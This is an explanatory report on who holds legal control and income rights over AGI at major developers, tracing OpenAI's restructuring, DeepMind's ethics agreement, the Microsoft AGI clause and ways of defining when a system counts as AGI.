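# Who should govern AGI once it exists: the rights of nonprofits, investors, governments and the public

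## What there is to govern, and the rights that can be held over it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) refers to AI systems that can do most of the mental work people do. Definitions vary, and the one a contract uses can affect large sums of money. In a letter to California's attorney general, OpenAI (2025), the developer of ChatGPT, quoted its Charter's definition: "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Whoever directs such a system could do the work of a large company, or of an army's planning staff, for the cost of running the computers. Governing AGI means deciding who may direct it and who receives the money it makes, and giving someone the means to enforce those decisions.

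Companies build these systems, so for now charters, share terms, and contracts with investors and suppliers mostly determine who holds which rights over them. Some of these documents are unusual for a business, and developers keep rewriting them. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the organisation began as a nonprofit in 2015, added a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 and reorganised the two in October 2025.

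### What a developer controls

A board or a government can govern AGI only by controlling concrete things, and the most compact of these is the file of model weights. The weights are the numbers, often hundreds of billions of them, that training produces and that determine how the system responds. Anyone with a copy and enough computers can run the system or train it further, including to remove its safeguards, and the developer has no way to recall a stolen copy.

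Computing power is bulky and expensive by comparison, and much harder to hide. A developer needs it to train a model and, every day, to serve its users, but it may well belong to someone else. Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026) describes a contract under which Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing. SpaceX also owns xAI, which competes with Anthropic. SpaceX's leverage depends on the terms of the contract and on how fast Anthropic could find the same capacity elsewhere, but a supplier on that scale may affect what a developer can do even if it has no vote in the company.

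Research methods are harder to define. They include the code, the training data, the recipes for combining them and the knowledge of what failed, and much of this is in employees' heads. Methods outlast any single model, because the people who know them can build the next one. Anthropic's seven co-founders, for example, had all worked at OpenAI, as TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* recounts. An arrangement that covers only "the AGI" leaves out the means of building a successor.

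Governance also covers the decision to release a system or to stop it. A developer can use a model only internally, open it to a few testers, sell access over the internet, or publish the weights for anyone to download. The developer can still withdraw the system unless it has published the weights.

Different people can hold the power to approve a release and the power to block it. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, reports that OpenAI's chief executive, or a designee, decides whether a model is safe enough to release after an internal advisory group has assessed it. A safety committee of the nonprofit can halt the release even if the model meets the company's own thresholds. Stokel-Walker also reports that Anthropic's share-offering prospectus leaves unclear who has the final say there. A power to halt a "release" may not cover a system that a developer uses only internally,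 and a developer with an AGI would have strong reasons to use it internally first, for instance on its own research.

### The rights inside "ownership"

Ownership ordinarily includes the rights to use a thing, lend it, sell it and keep what it earns. For AGI, it helps to consider these rights separately. In *Democratising AI*, Seger, Ovadya and colleagues (2023) similarly found that calls to "democratise" AI could mean spreading its use, development, profits or governance. They warn against equating democratisation with wider access, since a person can have a chatbot on their phone but no say in how its maker runs it. Describing the arrangements that developers have written requires a slightly longer list.

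- The right to decide on release and halting, which covers whether a system goes into service, in what form, and when it comes out again.
- The right to use the system, whether for research, for products or, in a government's hands, for defence.
- The right to give others access, by selling subscriptions, licensing the model or publishing its weights, and the right to refuse.
- The right to receive income, through dividends, a rising share price or a fixed cut of revenue.
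- The right to sell or transfer the system, or to sell the company that holds it, which usually comes to the same thing.
- The right to appoint and remove the people who decide. Its holder can in time change almost any decision, though perhaps too slowly to stop a particular one.
- The right to enforce the rules in court. Where nobody has it, a promise rests on the goodwill of whoever made it.

Control rights are the rights to decide on release, use, access and sale, and to choose the people who make those decisions. An income right is a claim on earnings, and a person can hold one without having any control.

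Anthropic owns Claude, but that settles very little because the rights over the model are spread so widely. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files before selling shares to the public, trustees with no financial stake elect most of the directors. The co-founders jointly hold a single share that carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters but no income. Business partners hold shares with the same income as everyone else's but almost no votes. Customers use the model on terms that Anthropic sets, and SpaceX owns some of the machines.

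A party can also control a company without owning what it makes. In May 2025 Not For Private Gain, a campaign by AI researchers and legal scholars against OpenAI's restructuring plans, compared the safeguards in OpenAI's old structure with those in the new proposal. According to the comparison, under the old structure the nonprofit would own any AGI that OpenAI developed. For the proposal, the campaign listed nonprofit ownership of AGI as "no by default", although OpenAI had by then promised that the nonprofit would stay in control. A nonprofit in that position could choose the company's directors, but the company would own the AGI.

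### Legal forms

People hold these rights through a small number of legal forms. In an ordinary corporation, shareholders elect directors, and directors hire and dismiss the chief executive. The directors have a fiduciary duty, which is a legal duty to serve someone else's interest or a stated purpose rather than their own interest. They owe this duty to the company and its shareholders, which in practice mostly means looking after the value of the shares.

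A charity has no shareholders. Its directors owe their duty to the purpose it commits itself to, and it receives tax exemption and other privileges in return for that commitment. OpenAI's founders set it up as a charity under section 501(c)(3) of the US tax code. In November 2023, its board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. As TIME explains, the directors could do this because they had no duty to increase profits for shareholders. Altman returned within days, after pressure from staff and investors, so the directors' right to make the decision did not ensure that they could enforce it.

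A charity has no shareholders to hold it to its purpose, so in the United States that job falls mainly to the state attorney general, a state's chief legal officer. Frazier (2025), in *Why OpenAI's Corporate Structure Matters to AI Development*, likens OpenAI's founding purpose to a contract with California and Delaware. The attorneys general of those two states had to judge whether the restructuring was compatible with that purpose. Frazier doubts that state officials have the resources or the political will for supervision on this scale.

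A public benefit corporation (PBC) falls between the two forms. It has shareholders and can pay them, but Delaware's statute, which Frazier quotes, requires its directors to balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a public benefit named in its certificate of incorporation. A PBC's directors may put that benefit first, as a charity's directors must do with its purpose, but within wide limits they may also choose not to. Delaware law lets shareholders with a large enough stake sue over how the directors strike the balance, but doesn't give that right to the other people whose interests the directors must consider.

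In a trust, trustees hold property on behalf of someone else, normally a named person who can go to court if the trustees misbehave. A purpose trust serves a purpose instead of a person. This suits a body meant to serve humanity at large, but it leaves no beneficiary who can sue, so whoever writes the trust has to give someone the power to enforce it. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees elect most of the company's directors, is a purpose trust under Delaware common law, according to Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*.

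A corporation can separate votes from money by issuing several classes of share, each with its own votes and its own claim on income. At Alphabet, the parent of Google and of its AI laboratory Google DeepMind, a Class A share carries one vote, a Class B share ten and a Class C share none. Alphabet's *2026 Proxy Statement* (2026) lists about 5.82 billion Class A and 836 million Class B shares in April 2026, which together carry about 14.2 billion votes. Larry Page, one of the two founders, held 389 million Class B shares, which gave him 27.4% of the votes with under 6% of the voting shares. Sergey Brin, the other founder, had 25.3% of the votes. Together they can outvote all other shareholders with about 11% of the voting shares, and an even smaller percentage of all shares if Class C is included.

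### Who has the last word in December 2026

Whitehead, in *The IPO wave will enshrine the AI gods’ control over the future*, describes how founder control of this kind spread from Alphabet and Meta to the newer developers. SpaceX, which absorbed xAI on 2 February 2026, has gone furthest. Its Class B shares carry ten votes each and elect a majority of the board by themselves, according to its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Fortune (2026) put founder Elon Musk's share of the votes after the public offering at about 82.4%. SpaceX is therefore a "controlled company" under Nasdaq rules, exempt from certain requirements on board independence, and Anthropic has the same status.

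Shareholders of Meta, which owns Facebook, have filed a proposal asking the company to publish voting results by share class, which would show outsiders how holders of ordinary shares voted. The text is in PRI's *Disclose Votes by Share Class at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*. Meta's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, controls a majority of the votes, so the proposal can pass only if he wants it to.

Alibaba, the Chinese company that makes the Qwen models, gives a partnership of senior managers the right to nominate a simple majority of its directors, according to its 2025 annual report. The Chinese state also has power over the country's developers, mainly through regulation, which the share register may not show. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company must undergo a security assessment and file its algorithm with the regulator if it offers the public a generative AI service that could shape opinion.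 State-backed funds have also taken stakes of about 1%, known as golden shares and often paired with a board seat, in subsidiaries of some large internet companies, including a media unit of Alibaba. These measures give the state power over what reaches the public, but the 2023 rules do not cover a model that a company only uses internally. Public documents reveal little about how far officials steer the laboratories informally.

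The table gives, for each developer, whoever can choose most of the people who decide.

| Developer | Final control | Source |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that appoints all the company's directors and can replace them at any time | OpenAI |
| Anthropic | The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of directors; the co-founders control most other shareholder votes | Anthropic |
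| Alphabet (Google DeepMind) | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, with 52.7% of the votes between them | Alphabet |
| SpaceX (xAI) | Elon Musk, through Class B shares that elect a majority of the board | SpaceX |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg, with about 61% of the votes on roughly 13% of the equity | PRI |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | A partnership of senior managers nominates a majority of directors; the state regulates public release | Alibaba's 2025 annual report |

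Two of these entries are less settled than they look. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as allowing Anthropic's founders and employees, acting together, to overrule the trust. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that the trust also cannot directly dismiss the chief executive. It would have to work through the directors it elects. SpaceX itself may change, because committees of independent directors are discussing a merger with Tesla, Musk's car maker, according to Engadget's *SpaceX and Tesla are exploring a possible merger*. Musk takes no part in the talks but would still hold the deciding vote on the SpaceX side.

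### Who claims the rights

Investors claim a say because they bear the losses. Fortune (2026) reported that a group of fund overseers wrote a letter of objection when SpaceX prepared to sell shares. They objected that shareholders would carry most of the economic risk while Musk held the votes, and that Musk could be removed from the top posts only if he voted for it himself.

The people who build the systems claim to understand them best and care most about the outcome. *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* (Wang, Kerber and Dastin, 2026) quotes Anthropic's description of its co-founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission".

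A body bound to a mission has a different kind of claim, since it is supposed to have no stake of its own. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* argued that nonprofit control over AGI development was so important to OpenAI's charitable purpose that giving up that control would violate the purpose.

Governments claim authority over anything that affects public safety or national defence, and they can assert it to very different degrees. Frazier proposes a federal charter for the leading American laboratories, under which Congress or another single authority would approve their corporate structure. A government could also direct the development of AGI itself, or take over a company that had built it.

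Everyone else has a claim too, because AGI would change their work and their safety whether or not they agreed to it. The PBC statute recognises their interests but gives them no vote, and Seger and colleagues treat a wider say in governance as the part of democratisation that has to settle conflicts among the other parts. Most of these people own no shares in any developer, and most live outside the United States and China, so they cannot vote for the governments that regulate the companies in the table.

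## Reading a developer's papers, and who governs when they are silent

Anyone who wants to write or judge an arrangement for AGI has to begin with the rights that already exist. A developer's documents set most of these rights, and general law supplies the rest. It helps to start with a narrow question, such as "Who decides what happens to an AGI once OpenAI has built it?", because a reader can check each document for the answer, clause by clause. This is more useful than asking whether a nonprofit controls OpenAI, since a yes would settle very little about who makes that decision.

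### The documents and what to look for

- The certificate of incorporation creates the company and is a public record. Look for the purpose that binds the directors, for who elects them, and for whose consent an amendment needs.
- The bylaws, or the operating agreement of a limited liability company, set out how the business runs. Look for anything that outranks profit. Companies often keep these private. As Not For Private Gain (2025) noted in its May letter, the operating agreement of OpenAI's for-profit arm put the mission ahead of profit, but outsiders knew only the passages that OpenAI chose to quote.
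- A charter or statement of principles contains promises. Look for a binding document that incorporates them. In its Charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that comes close to AGI first, and to start helping it. According to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), this would bind the company legally only if it were in the certificate of incorporation, and it isn't.
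- Investor contracts give investors things to use and things to block. Look for the events that change their rights. Obsolete's *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General* reports that SoftBank invested $30 billion in OpenAI with the right to take back $10 billion if the company did not restructure. A term like that can reshape a company before its certificate changes.
- Licences and service agreements determine who may run, copy or modify the models. Look for the difference between owning the technology and having access to it.
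- Agreements with regulators may add duties that company law lacks. Look for who can enforce them and how they end. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) records the terms on which that office let OpenAI restructure. A San Francisco court hears any dispute, and the agreement ends only if both sides consent in writing.

Testimony, blog posts and interviews come last because they rarely give anyone a right. They show what a developer's leaders believed the arrangement was, or wanted others to believe, and they can help a reader find a relevant clause.

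A reader checking whether a particular holder has a right can mark each document "yes" if a clause gives that holder the right, and copy out the clause. The entry is "no" if a clause gives the right to somebody else or takes it away, and "not said" in every other case. Each "not said" entry also notes whether the document lacks the clause or the company has not published the document. A missing clause is some evidence of what the parties agreed, but an unpublished document is not. Because somebody always holds the right under general law, the entry names that holder too.

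It is easy to read a developer's silence too generously. In September, Not For Private Gain (2026) graded OpenAI's compliance with each term of its agreements with California and Delaware, and marked several terms "presumed compliant". One of them concerns a contract that should let the nonprofit's safety committee approve or refuse the company's safety decisions. OpenAI has not published that contract or confirmed that it is still in place. "Not said" would have been a better grade, because someone who reads only the grades could mistake a presumption for a finding.

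### The default rule

If a Delaware company trains an AGI and its documents don't mention AGI, ordinary company law determines who governs the system.

The company holds the weights, the code and the trade secrets. It is a legal person with its own property, and its contracts with employees normally transfer their inventions to it. Shareholders own shares in the company, but they don't own the model.

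The board decides what the company does with this property. Section 141(a) of the Delaware General Corporation Law puts the board in charge of a corporation's business and affairs, unless the statute or the certificate of incorporation provides otherwise. The certificate is therefore the natural place for a promise about AGI. The California Attorney General used this exception in 2025 by requiring a clause, written to fit section 141(a), under which the directors of OpenAI's PBC may consider only the mission when they decide on safety and security.

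Voting shareholders have less power than people tend to assume. The Delaware Supreme Court, in a passage that Not For Private Gain quoted, called shareholders' control "often latent and indirect in form". Shareholders elect directors, can sometimes remove them, and accept or reject fundamental transactions that the directors propose, such as a merger, but they can't order the board to release a model or hold one back.

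Members of the public have no claim unless a statute or a charitable duty gives them one. Delaware's PBC statute helps them very little, since it leaves enforcement to larger shareholders. According to Not For Private Gain, written more than a decade after the statute passed, there were no known reported cases of such shareholders enforcing a company's public benefit. A charitable duty is stronger, since an attorney general can sue to enforce it. But the duty binds the charity, and affects a company only to the extent that the charity controls it.

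None of these steps depends on how capable the system is. In law, an AGI would be the company's next product, and the board that oversaw the last model would oversee it too. A reasonable case for keeping this rule is that it puts one body in charge that can act quickly, everyone knows in advance which body that is, and a legislature can still regulate the company from outside. The case against it is that company law developed around businesses whose failures mainly hurt investors, creditors and staff, while an AGI failure could hurt people who have no connection with the company.

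### How OpenAI's nonprofit lost its claim to AGI

OpenAI's *Certificate of Incorporation* (2015) created a non-stock corporation, which has no shareholders to elect its board. Its stated purpose in the 2020 version was to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, not to serve anyone's private gain. When OpenAI announced its for-profit arm in 2019, it gave the nonprofit's board control of that arm and had investors and employees sign agreements that put the Charter first. It also warned that it might "update our implementation as the world changes".

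In May 2023 Altman gave a Senate subcommittee a written list of the safeguards in this structure, including that "AGI technologies are explicitly reserved for the Nonprofit to govern." Not For Private Gain (2025), an open letter from April of that year, tied this reservation to the nonprofit's control of the for-profit arm and to the contract with Microsoft, a major investor, which gave Microsoft no right to AGI technologies.

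Altman used the word "govern", whereas the campaign's own table had AGI "belong" to the nonprofit. OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) states that the nonprofit transferred certain assets to the for-profit arm in 2019 in exchange for equity, and that the nonprofit's charitable assets now consist principally of equity. If so, the for-profit arm probably owned the models all along, and the nonprofit had the right to decide what happened to them. For most purposes the right to decide is more valuable than ownership, but it is also easier to lose, because a change in the surrounding structure can end it without anyone having to buy it.

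The reservation gave the nonprofit options that an ordinary company's board would struggle to justify to its shareholders. It could have kept an AGI off the market, since no investor had a contractual right to sell it, offered subsidised access, or handed control to a government body. Fortune (2024) reported that investors would get none of the financial benefits of an AGI under this arrangement. OpenAI had not committed itself to any of these options, and none was ever tested. After the board had to take Altman back in November 2023, it is doubtful that the nonprofit could have withheld a system worth so much to staff and investors.

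In December 2024, OpenAI published a plan under which a PBC would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business", while the nonprofit would hire staff for charitable work in areas such as health care, education and science (OpenAI, 2024). The plan defined AGI in a footnote but did not say who would govern it. It described the mission as "a continuous objective rather than just building any single system". That makes a reservation difficult, because it has to apply to a particular system or from a particular day. But a definition and someone to apply it would also have dealt with this difficulty.

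OpenAI said it was restructuring mainly to raise more money. In 2019 it had expected to need about $10 billion to build AGI. By the end of 2024 large companies were investing hundreds of billions in AI, and investors wanted conventional shares. In May 2025 OpenAI added that its capped-profit structure had made sense when one AGI effort looked likely to dominate, but no longer did now that many companies were in the field. OpenAI used this argument to justify dropping the profit caps, but it also weakens the case for reserving AGI for the nonprofit, because withholding AGI achieves much less if three competitors are selling theirs.

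The signatories of the April 2025 letter, who included former OpenAI employees and the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart, Joseph Stiglitz and Geoffrey Hinton, thought that no price could compensate the nonprofit for losing control, because money could not buy it as much influence over AGI as it already had. They compared the plan to a charity for safe nuclear technology selling its control of the Manhattan Project in 1943 to pay for other good works. OpenAI's position was that without capital it would fall behind and have no AGI to govern. The campaigners replied that the charity's purpose was for AGI to go well, whoever built it, and that its duty to the public was what set OpenAI apart from its competitors. They disagree about whether a well-funded OpenAI without the reservation would do more good than a poorer one with it, and documents cannot settle that because it requires a forecast of behaviour.

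OpenAI had not said who would hold AGI under the plan, so Not For Private Gain applied the default rule and concluded that AGI would presumably belong to the PBC and its investors. It therefore entered "No by default" for the nonprofit. The campaigners also asked the attorneys general to put the question to OpenAI directly.

In May 2025, after OpenAI had promised that the nonprofit would stay in control, the company's lawyers wrote in a letter that the nonprofit would "enjoy access to the PBC's intellectual property and technology". Obsolete, which obtained the letter, took this to suggest that the nonprofit would "merely have a license". That is a fair inference, but the lawyers did not mention a licence or say who would own the technology. They also left out the reservation that Altman had described two years earlier.

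The agreement that the California Attorney General signed in October 2025 doesn't assign the right to govern AGI either. The term appears three times: in the preamble, in a clause on information for the chair of the safety committee, and in a clause on risks to teenagers and others. Another clause makes the document the parties' entire agreement and excludes any other understandings, so nobody can treat Altman's testimony as part of it.

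In November, Not For Private Gain changed its entry to a plain "No". The nonprofit had no right to govern AGI beyond its approval of safety decisions and its power over the directors, and Microsoft's rights no longer excluded AGI. The campaigners called this "a poignant loss", though they accepted that the reservation would have been hard to reconcile with OpenAI's plans to sell shares to the public. The firmer entry was justified because the new company's documents, which did not yet exist in April, were now available to check. OpenAI had filed the certificate and signed the agreements, so the absence of a clause was now evidence that the nonprofit had no such right.

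The table records whether the nonprofit has a separate right to govern AGI once it exists.

| Document | Entry | Note |
|---|---|---|
| Altman's testimony, May 2023 | Yes | A statement about the structure, and the operating agreement behind it was private |
| OpenAI's plan, December 2024 | Not said | By default, the PBC's board governs |
| OpenAI's lawyers' letter, May 2025 | Not said | By default, the PBC's board, which the nonprofit would appoint |
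| California Attorney General's agreement, October 2025 | Not said | The same, but the nonprofit can halt a release on safety grounds |
| OpenAI's current structure page | Not said | AGI appears only in the mission |

### Whether choosing the directors is enough

OpenAI's lawyers replied to such worries that the nonprofit alone would appoint the PBC's directors and could remove them at any time for any reason, and that the company could not be sold or change its mission without the nonprofit's consent. Businesses would ordinarily call this control. Directors who could lose their seats at any time will usually find out what the nonprofit wants before they act, and the nonprofit can choose people who already share its view of what should happen to an AGI.

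But directors also have legal duties, whoever appointed them. Dorff and Whitmer (2025), in *OpenAI Must Remain Accountable to the Public and its Charitable Purpose*, point out that a PBC's board is still free to put profit first even if a nonprofit picked every member. Not For Private Gain added that if the nonprofit replaced the directors, the new ones would face the same circumstances and the same duty, and might feel bound to make the same choice. That is a little too pessimistic, because the law also lets directors put the public purpose first, and a nonprofit could keep replacing them until it found some who would. It might not have time to do that if the decision were about an AGI.

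In September 2026 every member of the nonprofit's board except Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, also sat on the company's board. If the nonprofit's directors dismissed the company's directors over a decision about AGI, they would therefore mostly be removing themselves from the company's board.

Shareholders other than the nonprofit also have some power over the board. Not For Private Gain found in the PBC's certificate that a two-thirds vote of shareholders can remove directors, though the other shareholders can't remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. The nonprofit held 26% of the shares when the restructuring closed, so the others would have needed about 90% of the remaining shares to remove a director without its support. Such a vote is unlikely, but it becomes less so as new share issues dilute the nonprofit's stake.

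A better test of the lawyers' reply is whether the nonprofit could still do what the reservation allowed. It can keep an AGI off the market for safety reasons, because its safety committee can halt a release, a power that Delaware News (2025) also lists among Delaware's conditions. Whether it could withhold an AGI because it would put too much power in one company's hands would depend on how broadly "safety and security" is interpreted. OpenAI has not published its interpretation.

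Subsidised access survives in part. The PBC's agreement with California requires it to give the nonprofit reasonable access to its research, models and staff without charge. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides. The nonprofit could use an AGI in its own charitable programmes, but the access must preserve the value of the intellectual property, which seems to rule out giving the weights away.

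The reply fails for a transfer to a public body. The company needs the nonprofit's written approval to sell material assets, so the nonprofit could veto a transfer, but no clause in the California agreement lets it order one. The PBC's directors would have to make that decision themselves, and they must weigh the shareholders' financial interests among other interests.

OpenAI could restore the reservation by amending the PBC's certificate. As of September 2026 it had not amended the certificate since the restructuring, according to Not For Private Gain, and the agreement on the nonprofit's access to technology was still unpublished. A public share offering would force more disclosure. O'Brien (2026) reported in *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* that the company had confidentially submitted draft papers in June, but Altman has since ruled out an offering in 2026 (The Indian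 Express, *OpenAI will not go public in 2026, says Sam Altman*, 2026). He has also predicted that OpenAI will have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of the year. If he is right, OpenAI will have what he considers AGI before outsiders can read the contracts that bear on it.

### DeepMind's ethics agreement

Google bought DeepMind, a London laboratory, in 2014 for a reported £400 million. The public has never seen DeepMind's most important document, the "Ethics and Safety Review Agreement". Hodson's *DeepMind and Google*, a 2019 article in The Economist's magazine 1843, is the original account of it. According to the central passage, which 9to5Google quotes, the two companies signed the agreement in the year before the sale, as part of an arrangement to prevent Google from taking control of DeepMind's intellectual property on its own. An ethics board would have sole control of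 any AGI that DeepMind created, "whenever it may be created". According to Futurism, DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis and his original team were in charge of that board.

The report that both sides signed rests on one unnamed person familiar with the deal. 9to5Google and Futurism were retelling the same article, so they don't confirm it independently. There is broader support for a looser promise. Google agreed at the time of the sale to set up an ethics and safety board, and three years later a Guardian journalist was still trying to find out where it was, in *Whatever happened to the DeepMind AI ethics board Google promised?*

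If the agreement was as reported, it was more specific than anything OpenAI has published, since it named AGI and who would control it. Its weakness was that Google owned the other party once the sale went through. A parent company normally chooses its subsidiary's directors, so it can get the subsidiary to change or end a contract between them unless an outsider has the right to object. The public would also have gained little from a board that DeepMind's founders controlled, because control would only have passed from one private group to another.

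The founders evidently wanted something stronger. Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent* (2021) excerpts a Wall Street Journal report on the negotiations. Among other ideas, the founders had proposed a legal structure used by nonprofit groups, because they thought no single company should control such powerful AI. In April 2021 Hassabis told staff that the talks were over and that an ethics board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review DeepMind's work. Two years later Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI research group (Alba and Love, 2023, *Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research teams*). The merger makes the old agreement harder to apply, even if it is still in force, because it's unclear whether a system built by the combined group would count as DeepMind's.

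Google does not appear to have published the agreement or stated whether it survived 2021. The entry for DeepMind is therefore "not said", with a note that the agreement is unpublished. Under the default rule, an AGI built at Google DeepMind would be governed by Alphabet's board, which Page and Brin have the votes to elect. Anyone who claims that an ethics board will govern it would need to produce the agreement as evidence.

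## Deciding when a system counts as AGI, and who may declare it

DeepMind's founders reportedly won an ethics board that would control any AGI, "whenever it may be created". That wording doesn't specify how to tell when AGI has been created. An arrangement that changes when AGI arrives needs a definition of AGI, someone to judge whether a system meets it, and a consequence of that judgment.

Without a definition of AGI, the judge can declare it whenever it suits them. If the parties name no judge, each side can reach its own answer, and the dispute may end up in court. Elon Musk sued OpenAI, in a case that went to trial in spring 2026, and wanted a legal determination on whether its models, including GPT-4, were approaching AGI, according to Observer's *The Real Stakes Behind Elon Musk's Showdown with Sam Altman* (2026). The court would have had to settle a scientific dispute about a three-year-old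 model at the request of a competing developer's owner. The jury rejected the suit in May, so Musk did not get the determination (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*).

A declaration of AGI is only an announcement unless it has consequences. If Altman's prediction is right, he could declare AGI by the end of 2026. Until April 2026, such a declaration could have cost Microsoft a great deal of money.

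### The AGI clause in Microsoft's contracts

When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in July 2019, OpenAI announced that it would license "some of our pre-AGI technologies" to the company. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows the public wording of this term from the announcement to its end. OpenAI did not say who would decide that a technology was no longer pre-AGI, and the only public definition of AGI was in its Charter. This hardly mattered while AGI looked remote, but the term shaped both companies' incentives for years, because a system that counted as AGI would fall outside Microsoft's licence. OpenAI therefore stood to gain from an early declaration and Microsoft from a late one.

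By November 2023, OpenAI had stated on its website that the nonprofit's board, which then had six members, would decide when a system counted as AGI. Anthony Casey, a law professor at the University of Chicago, told VentureBeat that it was unusual for a board to decide something so specific, but he saw no legal obstacle. Suzy Fulton, a lawyer who advises start-ups, pointed to the board's duty to the mission and to the rule that most members hold no equity in OpenAI. Those safeguards limited the members' personal stake in the decision but did less to address OpenAI's dependence on Microsoft for money and computers, which gave even a conscientious board a reason to delay declaring AGI.

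The contract itself apparently contained a different test. According to a December 2024 report in The Information, quoted by Willison, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed in 2023 that OpenAI would achieve AGI only once it had developed systems with the "ability to generate" the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion in total. This test protects investors, who keep their rights until the technology can generate enough profit to pay them in full. Microsoft still benefited if AGI was declared late, and it could now cite OpenAI's accounts to oppose an early declaration.

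Fortune (2025) nevertheless reported that OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI, and that Microsoft was said to fear a premature declaration. The two reports are compatible if the contract let OpenAI judge its systems' "ability" to make the money, because that judgment is a forecast and OpenAI could have made an optimistic one. The contract is unpublished, so this is a guess.

In October 2025, Microsoft removed much of the risk that an AGI declaration posed to it. According to *OpenAI has an AGI problem*, OpenAI needed Microsoft's consent to restructure and risked losing part of SoftBank's investment if it did not do so by the end of the year. Under the new terms, as summarised by OpenAI (2025), an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration. Microsoft's rights to models and products would run through 2032 and cover models built after AGI. Verification would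 still end Microsoft's exclusive rights and OpenAI's revenue-share payments. It would also end Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which would otherwise last through 2030.

OpenAI therefore still gained from an early declaration. It had an extra reason to declare early because the definition of research included models intended only for internal use, so OpenAI could perhaps have kept a verified AGI in-house without giving Microsoft access. Microsoft mostly gained from delay, though a declaration would have lifted one restriction. The agreement let Microsoft pursue AGI independently, but until OpenAI declared AGI, it limited the computing power Microsoft could use to develop AGI with OpenAI's technology.

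The expert panel would only verify a declaration that OpenAI had made. Nothing in the summary let the panel open a review itself, so if OpenAI had declared nothing, the question would never have reached it. OpenAI also did not say who would choose the panel's members or what definition of AGI they would apply.

The amendment of 27 April 2026 removed most of the reasons for OpenAI and Microsoft to argue over when a system counts as AGI. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft continue through 2030, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" (OpenAI, 2026). *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* puts them at 20% of revenue, with the size of the cap undisclosed. Microsoft keeps its licence through 2032 but loses exclusivity, and it no longer pays OpenAI a share of its own revenue. Willison and Foley (2026), in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*, both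 concluded that the AGI clause was gone. Under the new terms for the payments and this licence, neither company gains from declaring AGI early or late. OpenAI's summary does not mention research methods, so a finding of AGI might still end Microsoft's access to them.

Fixed dates suited both companies. Microsoft got income that a declaration of AGI could not cut off, and OpenAI got formal permission to sell through other cloud providers, which it had already arranged to do. But OpenAI had presented the original clause as a way to leave AGI to the nonprofit and "the rest of humanity", and fixed dates don't serve that purpose, because Microsoft can use an AGI that OpenAI releases in 2027 through 2032.

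### The promise to stop competing

Another trigger, which would take effect shortly before AGI exists, is the Charter's promise to stop competing with a "value-aligned", safety-conscious project and help it instead (text in AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents). Separate agreements would settle the details case by case, but a typical condition might be "a better-than-even chance" of success within a set period, which Machine Herald (2026), an automated news site, gives as roughly two years.

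The Charter does not specify who would judge this, so OpenAI would have to decide for itself. It would need to find that a competitor was close to AGI, that the competitor had good values and took safety seriously, and that OpenAI was behind. OpenAI would lose much of its business by making those findings, whereas under the AGI clause it stood to gain from finding that AGI had arrived. Anthropic is a plausible beneficiary of the promise. In April 2026 David Berry, an analyst whom Foley quotes, described it as "arguably" the industry leader.

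Because the promise is not in the PBC's certificate, it has had little legal force since the 2025 restructuring. The PBC's directors could still honour it, but a competitor that asked for help would have no grounds to sue if they refused. The directors would also need antitrust advice, because courts are very suspicious of agreements between competitors to stop competing.

On 26 April 2026 OpenAI published a new statement of principles, *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), which does not include the promise. Altman wrote instead that OpenAI expects "periods" when it will need to collaborate with governments, international agencies and other AGI efforts before proceeding further. This commitment is much weaker, because a company can collaborate on safety while still competing for customers, and Altman gave no condition that would start such a period.

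Machine Herald went slightly too far in describing this as the removal of the promise, because Altman did not mention the promise or withdraw the Charter. Willison, writing a day later, found the Charter's text unchanged since at least 2019. The Charter therefore still contains the promise, though OpenAI's newer document does not. Altman also wrote that OpenAI would be transparent about when, how and why its principles change. OpenAI could easily keep to that by stating explicitly whether the promise still stands.

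### Which kind of trigger to choose

The table compares five kinds of trigger by how clear they are, how hard they are to game, and whether they take effect at a useful time.

| Trigger | Clarity | Resistance to gaming | Timeliness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic output, as in the Charter | Low, because "most", "work" and "outperform" all need interpretation | Moderate, since a developer can choose favourable comparisons but does not control the economy | Late, if the judge waits for economic data |
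| Profit | High for past profit, low for the ability to earn it | Low, since a developer can spend more or hold back a product | Late, and a system used only internally may earn nothing |
| Test scores | High | Low, since a developer can train for the test, or underperform to stay below a limit | Early, until scores reach the test's ceiling |
| Expert panel | As good as the definition it applies | High if neither side controls the appointments | Good only if the panel can start a review itself |
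| Fixed date | Very high | Very high | Unrelated to what the system can do |

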